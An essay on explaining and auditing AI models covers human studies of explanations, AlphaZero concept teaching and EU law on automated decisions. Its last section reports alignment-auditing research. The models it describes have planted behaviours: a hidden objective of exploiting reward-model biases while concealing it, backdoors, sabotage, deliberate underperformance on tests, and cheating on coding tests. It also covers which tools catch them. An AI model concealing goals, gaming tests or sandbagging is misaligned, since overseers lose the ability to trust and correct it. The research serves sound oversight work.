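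### Understanding, trust and better decisions

One of the three things these experiments measured was how well people understood the model, meaning how well they could predict its output. The short formula clearly improved this. In a small pilot study, people who had seen the formula began to price new apartments as the model would, before they saw its prediction.

Trust can mean what people say about a model or how much they rely on it. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had the eight-fact model with hidden coefficients. But they did not rely on the model more, and in the second experiment the difference in confidence was not significant.

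To make better decisions, people must rely on the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. They can't tell which it is from the formula alone, even if they know it completely, because it produces \$1,516,000 for the apartment with three bathrooms in the same way as \$840,000 for the ordinary one. They also need to know something the model doesn't. Psychologists call this the broken leg problem. A model may predict very well whether someone will go to the cinema this week, but we should ignore its prediction if we know that the person has a leg in plaster.

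The coefficients show that the two-fact model leaves out bedrooms and adds as much to the price for a third bathroom as for the first. Few participants seem to have worked out from this where the model would fail. The researchers did so when they designed the invented apartments. They say this kind of analysis would have been harder with a model whose workings they could not see.

The same complete description helped people who were looking for failures and hindered people who were pricing one apartment. This seems to me the most important result for anyone who wants to use a trace, and it gives some reason to expect traces to help auditors more than customers. But the participants were laypeople who spent a short time with one linear model and received a fixed payment of between \$1 and \$2.50, regardless of accuracy. An estate agent who used the formula every day might learn to spot its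 mistakes.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas by example

A description can also help people without explaining anything about how the model works. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside a chess program for ideas that human players lack, then taught those ideas to grandmasters through examples.

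AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, learned chess without using human games and plays better than any person. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and compared it with lines that it had considered and rated lower. They then looked for a vector v that would distinguish the two at every step:

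$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ \geq\ v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t$$

Here z⁺ stands for the network's activations at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ for those at the same step of a worse one. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a layer had only three neurons, with activations (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (4, 1, 3) in the worse one. The vector (0, 2, −1) gives 9 for the preferred line and −1 for the worse one, so it satisfies the inequality. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

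The researchers favoured vectors with few non-zero entries, to leave out whatever was irrelevant to the plan. Each vector is a direction in a layer's activations, like the features that others find with sparse autoencoders, but it represents a plan that unfolds over several moves rather than a single position.

To decide where to look, the researchers compared AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those from human games in 7,857. The positions in AlphaZero's games were no more varied than those in the human games, so the extra directions may represent ideas that rarely occur in human play.

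Most of the vectors were useless for teaching, and the researchers filtered them in two steps:

- *Teachability.* They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these improved much less. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
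- *Novelty.* They tried to reconstruct each remaining vector from directions found in human games, and then from directions found in AlphaZero's games. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error however many directions they used, which removed another 27.1%.

At these rates, 1,000 candidates would leave 24 after the first step and 17 or 18 after the second.

### Four grandmasters

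Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first solved puzzles illustrating three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles illustrating the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles at random between the first and last stages and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated.

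In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened the defences around Black's king, so several moves later White could profitably sacrifice the queen, the most valuable piece. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster's score on puzzles illustrating this concept rose from none of four to two of four.

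All four players improved:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The published table gives +6 for the last player, which doesn't match the counts.)

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but with that mix of rises and falls, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least about 0.3. The evidence for a real gain is therefore weaker than the published figure suggests, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation.

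The lack of a control group matters more. When the researchers taught concepts to the earlier versions of AlphaZero, they also trained some on random positions, so they could separate the effect of a concept from that of general practice. They had no such comparison for the grandmasters. The later puzzles may have been easier by chance, or a dozen surprising solutions may have encouraged the players to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but reply that world champions already look for such moves routinely. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

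Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's move. Since AlphaZero is much stronger than any grandmaster, players who agree with it more often should play better, but the study did not measure their play in real games.

A fairer test would compare two sets of lessons. Half the players would study positions grouped by concept vectors, and the other half would study ungrouped positions of equal difficulty in which AlphaZero's choice was surprising. If both halves improved equally, the players would have learned from AlphaZero's moves alone. The researchers could have collected those by running the program, so searching its activations would have added nothing. There are too few world champions for this experiment, but strong club players might do.

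If the improvement is real, the grandmasters made better decisions without understanding the model any better. They learned something about chess from the lessons, but they saw no vectors, neurons or traces, and nothing that would help them explain how AlphaZero calculates a move. In the apartment experiments, by contrast, participants understood the model better but priced apartments no more accurately.

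It is also hard to say exactly what the players learned, because nobody has fully put into words what the vector represents, even though it picks out the positions precisely. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They warn that this description may miss some of the concept's depth, and they say it isn't immediately clear what the positions illustrating it have in common. One of the grandmasters found an idea useful but "not natural".

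Orgad and colleagues list the study as an example of concrete, well-validated interpretability work. The work does seem concrete, since the lessons were specific enough for someone else to repeat. I would rate the validation lower, because the study had four players and no control group.

### Other tests with people

An explanation may fail to help because people already know what it tells them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures an explanation's value as the average accuracy of people who have it minus the average accuracy of people who don't. The paper applies this measure to two earlier experiments in which people judged texts with the help of an AI. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions when they had to recognise deceptive texts, but explanations hardly helped when they had to judge a text's sentiment.

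The paper attributes the difference to how much the explanations told people about the right answer beyond what they could work out themselves. Most readers can already tell whether a text is favourable, but they are much less sure whether it is honest. The paper therefore recommends first testing people without explanations, to find out what they are missing, and then choosing explanations that supply it.

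The same reasoning applies to traces of language models. Seeing that the "Texas" features were active doesn't help people answer the question if they already know that Austin is the capital of Texas. It is little help to those who don't know, because the same features might have led to a wrong answer. The trace would help only if it looked different when the model was wrong, and if the reader could recognise the difference.

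*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested people on features from inside a network, though not on decisions. The study started with 21 participants and used two features that a sparse autoencoder had found in an image model, one that responds to leafless branches and one that responds to bodies of water. Participants saw five images that strongly activated a feature, with scores showing where in each image it was active, and described what it responded to. They then predicted where it would be active in other images. The researchers excluded people whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, so the remaining participants were probably better than average at the task.

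Participants spent an average of 25 minutes on the two features, and the researchers used only two because of the effort involved. At that rate, checking the 257 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for the question about Texas would take about 54 hours. Reading ready-made descriptions of the neurons takes minutes, but the reader has to trust the descriptions.

No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 compares the decisions clinicians, programmers or lay users make with and without a unit-level trace, though one may exist. The apartment formula is the nearest substitute, but it is far shorter and more exact than any trace of a large network. Orgad and colleagues doubt that raw findings would be much use to such people. A radiologist, they write, needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, not which pixels were active. Learning that two layers interact doesn't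 help a developer much in finding a fault.

A trial with radiologists could fill part of the gap. All would see the same scans and AI diagnoses. One group would see nothing else, another would also see the trace, and a third would get a short statement, drawn from the trace, of the scan features the diagnosis depended on. Some of the diagnoses would have to be badly wrong, because the harm in the apartment experiments was clearest where the model had made a large mistake. Half of each group would record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, to test whether this protects radiologists as it seems to have protected people pricing apartments.

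## A refused phone contract and the European right to an explanation

European law sometimes entitles people to an explanation of an automated decision about them. In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU set out what such an explanation must contain. The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK. An automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy enough.

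CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision based solely on automated processing has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The agency told CK a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It argued that a trade secret protected the rest.

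In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough, because CK could not tell from it how the agency had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, and the city of Vienna was responsible for enforcing it. The city decided that the agency had already done its duty, although the agency had told CK nothing more since the ruling.

CK went back to court, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert's minimum was:

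- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the agency gave her for each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The agency's information suggested that her credit was very good, yet the actual profiling had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court therefore asked the Court of Justice whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can verify it.

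### Why a formula is not enough

The Court of Justice began with the word "meaningful", whose equivalents differ in meaning across the EU's official languages. The Dutch word means "useful" and the Romanian one "relevant", while the English and German words can mean both intelligible and valuable. The Court decided that these senses complement one another. It then reasoned that the right to an explanation exists so that people can contest an automated decision and give their own point of view, which they can't do properly if they don't understand the reasons for the decision.

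The Court concluded that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The agency could not meet this requirement by sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A complete trace would fail for the same reason. A company also cannot refuse to explain a decision because its system is complicated.

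This fits the pragmatic view of explanation and the apartment experiments, in which seeing the whole formula did not make people's estimates more accurate.

The explanation must let CK understand which of her data the agency used, rather than give her the formula. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent a change in those data would have led to a different result. The Court also said that if the profile that led to the refusal differed from the "equal weighting" result, the agency has to explain the difference, and CK can demand the actual profile under her general right to see her data.

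The judgment has a data protection authority or court check the explanation when trade secrets are at issue, and does not require that CK be able to check it herself. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled out an Austrian law that normally denied access whenever a business secret was at stake.

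The expert's list makes more sense for this second reader. A formula, a set of intervals and a year of other people's scores would be a poor explanation for most customers, but a court could use them to check whether the explanation the customer received was true. A customer with her own expert could use them too. The judgment doesn't stop a company from supplying a formula as well as a plain explanation.

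### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a separate right to an explanation. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation using an AI system, called a deployer, makes on the basis of the system's output. The system must be one of the high-risk kinds listed in Annex III, such as those for credit scoring, recruitment, marking students' work, deciding on welfare benefits or pricing life insurance. The right does not cover the safety systems for critical infrastructure that the annex also lists.

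Anyone affected by such a decision may ask for an explanation if it has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The wording concerns how the organisation reached its decision and does not mention the model's inner workings.

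In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) say that Article 86 gives a somewhat wider right than the GDPR right CK used. The GDPR right applies only to automated decisions. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice extended this to credit scores on which another company's decision largely depends. Wendehorst and Dorffner think Article 86 must go further and cover any use of a system that is liable to influence the result substantially. A job applicant might therefore have a claim under Article 86 even if a manager had considered the system's ranking before rejecting her.

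A deployer may not know enough to answer if, for example, it bought the scoring system from another company and sees only the scores. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that the companies that build such systems document their explanation methods, and that deployers could use this documentation to write their answers.

Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that it therefore does not apply to credit scoring at all, because the Consumer Credit Directive has its own right to an explanation of a credit assessment. Wendehorst and Dorffner, however, list credit scoring among the uses Article 86 covers. The two views may be compatible, since not every credit check is for a loan. CK's was for a phone contract, but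 she would probably still have to rely on the GDPR, because it already gives her a right to an explanation.

### When the right begins

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept that date for the Act in general but postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems. For systems in Annex III, those sections now apply from 2 December 2027.

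Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone, so on a literal reading the right already exists. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the article that determines which systems are high-risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that, in practice, the right takes effect only when the postponed part does. A court could disagree, since Annex III already shows which systems the legislators meant. Still, someone refused by an AI system today would be unwise to rely on Article 86.

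The Act may not cover many older systems even after December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act generally applies to high-risk systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private company that keeps using an unchanged scoring model from 2026 might never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86.

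None of this delays the GDPR right. The European Commission has also proposed amending the GDPR, but in August Kowalski (2026) reported in *AI Act* that the European Parliament was still considering the amendments.

### What would have had to be different

The Court's suggestion of describing a change in the data resembles a proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted explanations that would help people understand a decision, contest it or obtain a better one in future. Counterfactual explanations, like the advice to the refused loan applicant, don't require the company to disclose how its model works.

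A common way to find one is to search for altered data x′ that make the following as small as possible:

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here x is the person's real data, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered data, and y′ is the score the person needed. The function d measures how large the changes are, and λ sets the weight on reaching the needed score. The result is a small change to the data that would have been enough to reach that score.

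Suppose a phone company requires 40 points for a contract. It gives one point for each thousand euros of income and two for each year at the current address, and takes off 12 if the customer's postcode is on a list of areas with many unpaid bills. A customer who earns €30,000, has lived at her address for five years and has a listed postcode gets 30 + 10 − 12 = 28 points. She would have passed with an income of €42,000, with 11 years at the address, or with an unlisted postcode. She would also have passed with an income of €36,000 and eight years at the address.

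Each of these statements is true, but they have different uses. The income figure gives her a target. She is unlikely to move house for a phone contract, but the statement about her postcode might give her grounds for a complaint, particularly if most people in the listed areas belong to an ethnic minority. Górski gives a similar example, in which a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had been 50 or younger. The applicant can't act on that, but it could be evidence of age discrimination.

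The company chooses which statement to send, and a company worried about complaints will prefer to talk about income. Real systems use more data, which gives the company more choice. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) reports more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person with a common type of model, and finds no principled way to choose among them. When the company and the customer want the same thing, this variety helps because the company can look for the change that would be easiest for her. But *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) points out that when a refused borrower suspects discrimination, the lender has a reason to pick whichever explanation suits itself.

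A company could also tamper with the model. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) shows that a designer can train a model so that small changes in a person's data lead to very different counterfactuals, and that this works against several widely used methods. The training procedure assumes that the designer knows which method will produce the explanations. The company would know this if it produced them itself, but might not if an outside auditor did.

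Even an accurate counterfactual can be bad advice. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (2020) discusses several hidden assumptions behind such advice, including that the model will stay the same and that people can make the suggested changes. Our customer might spend two years raising her income to €42,000 and then find that the company now requires 45 points.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) considers one remedy, letting people query the model repeatedly, which would make it harder for a company to show them only convenient answers. The paper acknowledges that this creates privacy risks and that people may not know which evidence to look for. The phone customer, for example, would learn about the postcode only if she thought to ask about it.

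Górski argues that people need a legal justification for a decision as well as a technical account of how the system reached it. If the company told the customer everything about its formula, she would know why it refused her, but not why it thinks it may penalise her for where she lives. I think he is right that a technical account can't supply that justification. But she can hardly challenge the justification if the company has hidden the real reason for the refusal, so somebody still has to check the technical account.

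### Checking a short explanation against the model

Suppose the company tells the customer, "Your income was too low, and €42,000 would have been enough." An inspector who reruns the model with the higher income will find that the customer passes. The statement is true, so this test can't reveal that the company left out the postcode.

A company is easier to catch if it also says what it used, and catching it doesn't require a unit-level trace. If it claims to have considered only income and years at the address, she should have scored 40 points, but the records show 28. The expert's list of other people's scores would help, because someone at an unlisted postcode with the same income and years at the address would have scored 40. An inspector could also test "equal weighting" by applying that rule to CK's data and comparing the result with the profile that the operator received.

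An inspector can still test a neural network by changing one piece of data at a time and rerunning the model. A trace becomes more useful when the important factor isn't recorded in the data. Suppose the company stops using postcodes and trains a network on customers' shopping and travel, from which it can infer roughly where they live. Changing a single purchase might not change the score. Comparing refusal rates might show that people from some areas are refused more often, but not whether the network had inferred the area or was using some other difference between the customers.

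A trace of the refusal might lead the inspector to a group of units that respond to customers from those areas. The inspector would then ablate the units to see whether the refusal becomes an acceptance, and repeat the test on many other customers. If the results were consistent, an explanation that mentioned only income would have left out a factor that affected the decision. Marks and colleagues used a similar method to find and remove the features that made a classifier rely on gender. Finding no such units would be weaker evidence, since a trace can miss some of the ways an input affects the decision.

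Inspectors have powers that customers lack. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can demand all the information it needs for its work. The Digital Omnibus allows the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, to order companies to give it access to the systems it supervises and explain them. The Office can also appoint independent experts. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can get documents through the authorities that supervise the market.

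But a trace covers only the model. In CK's case the agency produced the score but the operator refused the contract, so even a perfect trace of the scoring system would not show why the operator required a particular score. The inspector also needs the version of the model that made the decision and the data it used that day. The AI Office can order companies to keep these records, but an order that comes years later may be too late. CK was refused the contract before October 2019, and the Court of Justice did not rule until February 2025.

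## Auditors looking for behaviour planted in a model

If an inspector finds nothing wrong with a real scoring system, either there was nothing to find or the inspection missed a problem. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by planting a behaviour. They train a hidden tendency into a model, then ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can count how often investigators find it. They can also measure what a tool adds by giving it to only some of the investigators.

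The test is fair only if the model otherwise resembles the ones people want to audit. *How to train your model organism* (2026) sets three conditions. The model must reliably show the behaviour in the intended situations and stay about as capable as the original. Its text and activations on general prompts should also show no obvious, unrealistic signs of the training. According to the paper, the study behind the best-known test of this kind reported only how often the model showed the behaviour.

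### The 2025 auditing game

Anthropic ran that test in 2025. Four teams investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had a hidden objective. AI companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of a human judge. The hidden objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, even where their scores are mistaken.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers planted the behaviour. They first trained the model on text that included documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, were harmless, but others, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor, were not. Further training then taught the model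 to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was. The auditors therefore had to find both the odd habits and the reason for them.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques used in the game, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success at this task "crucially relied on training data access". Someone who can search the data may find the Oxford documents, which describe the supposed biases in plain English. The three successes are therefore weak evidence that looking inside the network is what let the teams succeed.

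People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start fresh each time. The agents succeeded when they had a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the autoencoder's training text lacked the Oxford documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful autoencoder was little more than a complicated way of searching for those documents. Another of the paper's agents held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours planted in other test models.

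### What the activations added

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested whether an agent could find the objective without the training data. Their tool, a natural language autoencoder, consists of two networks that both start as copies of the audited model. One turns a list of activations h into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild h from the description alone. The researchers train them together to make the rebuilt version ĥ as accurate as possible, and report the fraction of variance explained:

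$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The tools in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions miss 20% to 40% of the variance. The descriptions also sometimes include invented details, such as the name of a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. They don't identify the units involved, so they aren't unit-level traces.

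The researchers trained this tool and a new sparse autoencoder on general text without the Oxford documents. They then gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 different combinations of tools. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the audited model had learned that its habits exploited documented biases in reward models.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of the written descriptions | Effect of the sparse autoencoder |
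|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the cause, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed | No reliable help |
| All of it | More successes | No reliable help |
| Only the first stage, which included the Oxford documents | No benefit, because searching already worked well | No reliable help |

Agents given only the first-stage data did better than agents given all of it. Those with all the data tended to assume that the problem came from the later training, so they mostly searched there.

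The written descriptions helped agents connect an odd habit to its cause, but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the tool to the response and read descriptions that referred to known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that linked it to the other habits. Agents could therefore find the habits through ordinary conversation, and the activations helped them explain several habits with a single account, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call unification.

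This test somewhat favoured the new tool. The researchers applied it at a layer where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained a version for a later layer, its descriptions often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the automatic grader to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which the earlier grader had undervalued. They checked the new grader against 22 reports that two of the researchers had marked by hand.

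### Comparing each neuron with the original

If auditors have a copy of the model from before the suspect training, they can look for what changed. Anthropic compares this to the "diff" tools that let programmers review the 50 lines an update changed instead of the whole program.

Shone and Dunlap made such a comparison neuron by neuron in November 2026. They studied models with three kinds of planted behaviour:

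- a backdoor, or hidden triggered response;
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more broadly;
- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from hidden signals in text that another model wrote.

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with its earlier version to identify neurons behind the trained behaviour, and built auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights. This could be an advantage with a backdoor, because someone who only talks to the model has to find the input that triggers it. They also conclude that the new training reuses functions that neurons already had. If that is generally true, descriptions of the original neurons will remain useful after a model has changed.

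In one reported case study, neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in a model. This shows that neurons can help, but not how often they would.

In the same study, neurons matched trained methods at steering but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. This matters less in an audit, because classifiers are trained on labelled examples, and auditors can't label examples of a behaviour before they know what it is.

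A cruder comparison can also work. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked at how further training on a narrow subject changes a model's activations. The basic calculation averages the change over many prompts:

$$\bar{\delta} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ h_{\text{after}}(x_i) - h_{\text{before}}(x_i) \right]$$

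Steering the model with this average often reveals the planted behaviour. For example, a model trained on false facts about cakes might write about baking when asked an unrelated question. Sheshadri and colleagues note that an agent using such comparisons identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

### Fifty-six models to audit

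Finding out which tools work in general requires testing them on more than one planted behaviour. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. These include flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. For each behaviour, they trained four versions of the model, two on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. In each pair, they trained one version more strongly against admitting the behaviour when asked.

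The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the model, and the researchers gave it one extra tool at a time. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations of each of the 56 models with each tool, for a total of 896 per tool.

| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
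|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second AI that writes many passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI that sets up chats in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second AI that supplies the opening words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools in the table work entirely from what the model writes. They did better than all five internal tools the researchers tested: honesty steering (the worst of the five), a second kind of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which converts activations from a middle layer into likely words) and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations).

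The average effect of the internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. With the weaker training against admitting the planted behaviour, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that learned from documents, but barely changed it for models that learned from conversations (34.4% with the tools, 33.5% without). With the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points for models that learned from documents and 3.8 points for models that learned from conversations.

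Across all 56 models, these gains and losses almost exactly cancel. But honesty steering accounts for much of the loss. The other four tools average about 3 points better than conversation alone, still far less than the 22.5-point gain from the best tool in the table.

Looking inside a model could make a large difference for particular behaviours. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. The autoencoder showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. However, the agent succeeded in 15 attempts with each of two tools that work from text, so looking inside the model was useful but not necessary.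 No internal tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. In two versions of that model, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts when it could read messages the model had written in the role of the user. In some of these messages, the user claimed to work at Anthropic.

Talking to a model isn't always enough to find planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another auditing game from 2025, in which teams that could see only the models' inputs and outputs could not identify which models were deliberately doing badly on tests.

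AuditBench also doesn't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent knows this. An investigation can succeed even with nine wrong guesses. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included benign models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. However, the saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they were doing. Two benign models are also too few to estimate how often false alarms occur, since a method that wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

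### From a clue to a conclusion

Some AuditBench tools produced the right evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often failed to use a tool, or used it badly. In two-thirds of the investigations where they could ask the model to continue a passage they had to write themselves, they never did. For some of the models trained on documents, a second AI reliably exposed the behaviour by writing many such passages. Agents who had to write the passages themselves found it only about 15% of the time, although the model was equally capable of revealing it in both cases.

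Tools could also distract agents from methods that would have worked. The agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts by conversation alone, but in only 37 when it was also given Petri's results. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those investigations it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. Petri did help with a model that agrees with users even when they are wrong, raising successes from 17 to 41 of 64. Honesty steering was more misleading, because the steered models often produced false confessions of faults and the agents investigated them.

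The third problem was interpreting clues. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the tests' expected answers. A sparse autoencoder showed relevant features, for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but agents kept asking general questions about coding and puzzles. Agents also misread clues from tools that don't look inside the model. Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as conversations went on, and agents mistook this for flattery.

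Checking whether evidence fits a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the hypothesis. Jonas and Kording could recognise the clock in the microprocessor's activity because they already had a list of its signals, but an auditor has no such list. The feature for programming formats was an accurate clue, but it fitted many possibilities, most of them innocent. The agent had less to work out from the written descriptions of Haiku's activations, because some referred directly to reward-model biases.

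A tool may therefore look better when researchers judge its output than when an auditor has to use it. Sheshadri and colleagues judged output while developing their tools because full investigations were too expensive to run for every design. Even after several rounds of filtering noise from the autoencoder's and oracle's results, those tools often failed to help. This may be partly because the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and much stronger ones now exist. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may narrow the gap. Their results therefore depend on both the tool and the investigator, and a person or a stronger agent might get more from the same features.

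### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model intensively on one subject, and Minder and colleagues showed that this leaves readable traces in the activations. An auditor who finds those traces may be detecting the training rather than the behaviour. A behaviour that arises by accident might develop gradually, among everything else the model learns, and leave no such traces.

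Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this objection by planting the same behaviours in several ways. Their 61 small models repeated false facts about baking cakes, favoured Italian food or brought up submarines when discussing the military. For each behaviour, they adjusted the training so that different versions showed it about equally often. Otherwise, auditors might have found the behaviour more easily in one version just because it appeared more often.

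In the most realistic method, the researchers repeated a stage of the model's original training with the behaviour worked into the data. An AI investigator using activation oracles found the right answer 10.8% of the time for these models, compared with an average of 41.1% for all the directly trained models. The rate was also low, at 16.3%, when a model learned the behaviour from another model's answers.

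These results support the objection, but not all planted behaviours were easy to find. The training methods that left the most readable behaviour varied with the behaviour, the model and the tool. People often suggest making the test harder by mixing unrelated text into the training data. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, this substantially reduced success in two, increased it in two and made little difference in four. The study used harmless behaviours in models with about a billion parameters, so dangerous behaviour in a much larger model might be easier or harder to read.

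Planting remains useful because no other method gives researchers a known answer against which to score an audit. Szablewski and colleagues recommend keeping it, but testing each tool on behaviours planted in many different ways and matched for how strongly the models show them, and giving little weight to any single result. AuditBench partly meets this standard because it has four versions of each behaviour. There is also some evidence from behaviour that nobody planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that written descriptions of activations helped diagnose problems in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

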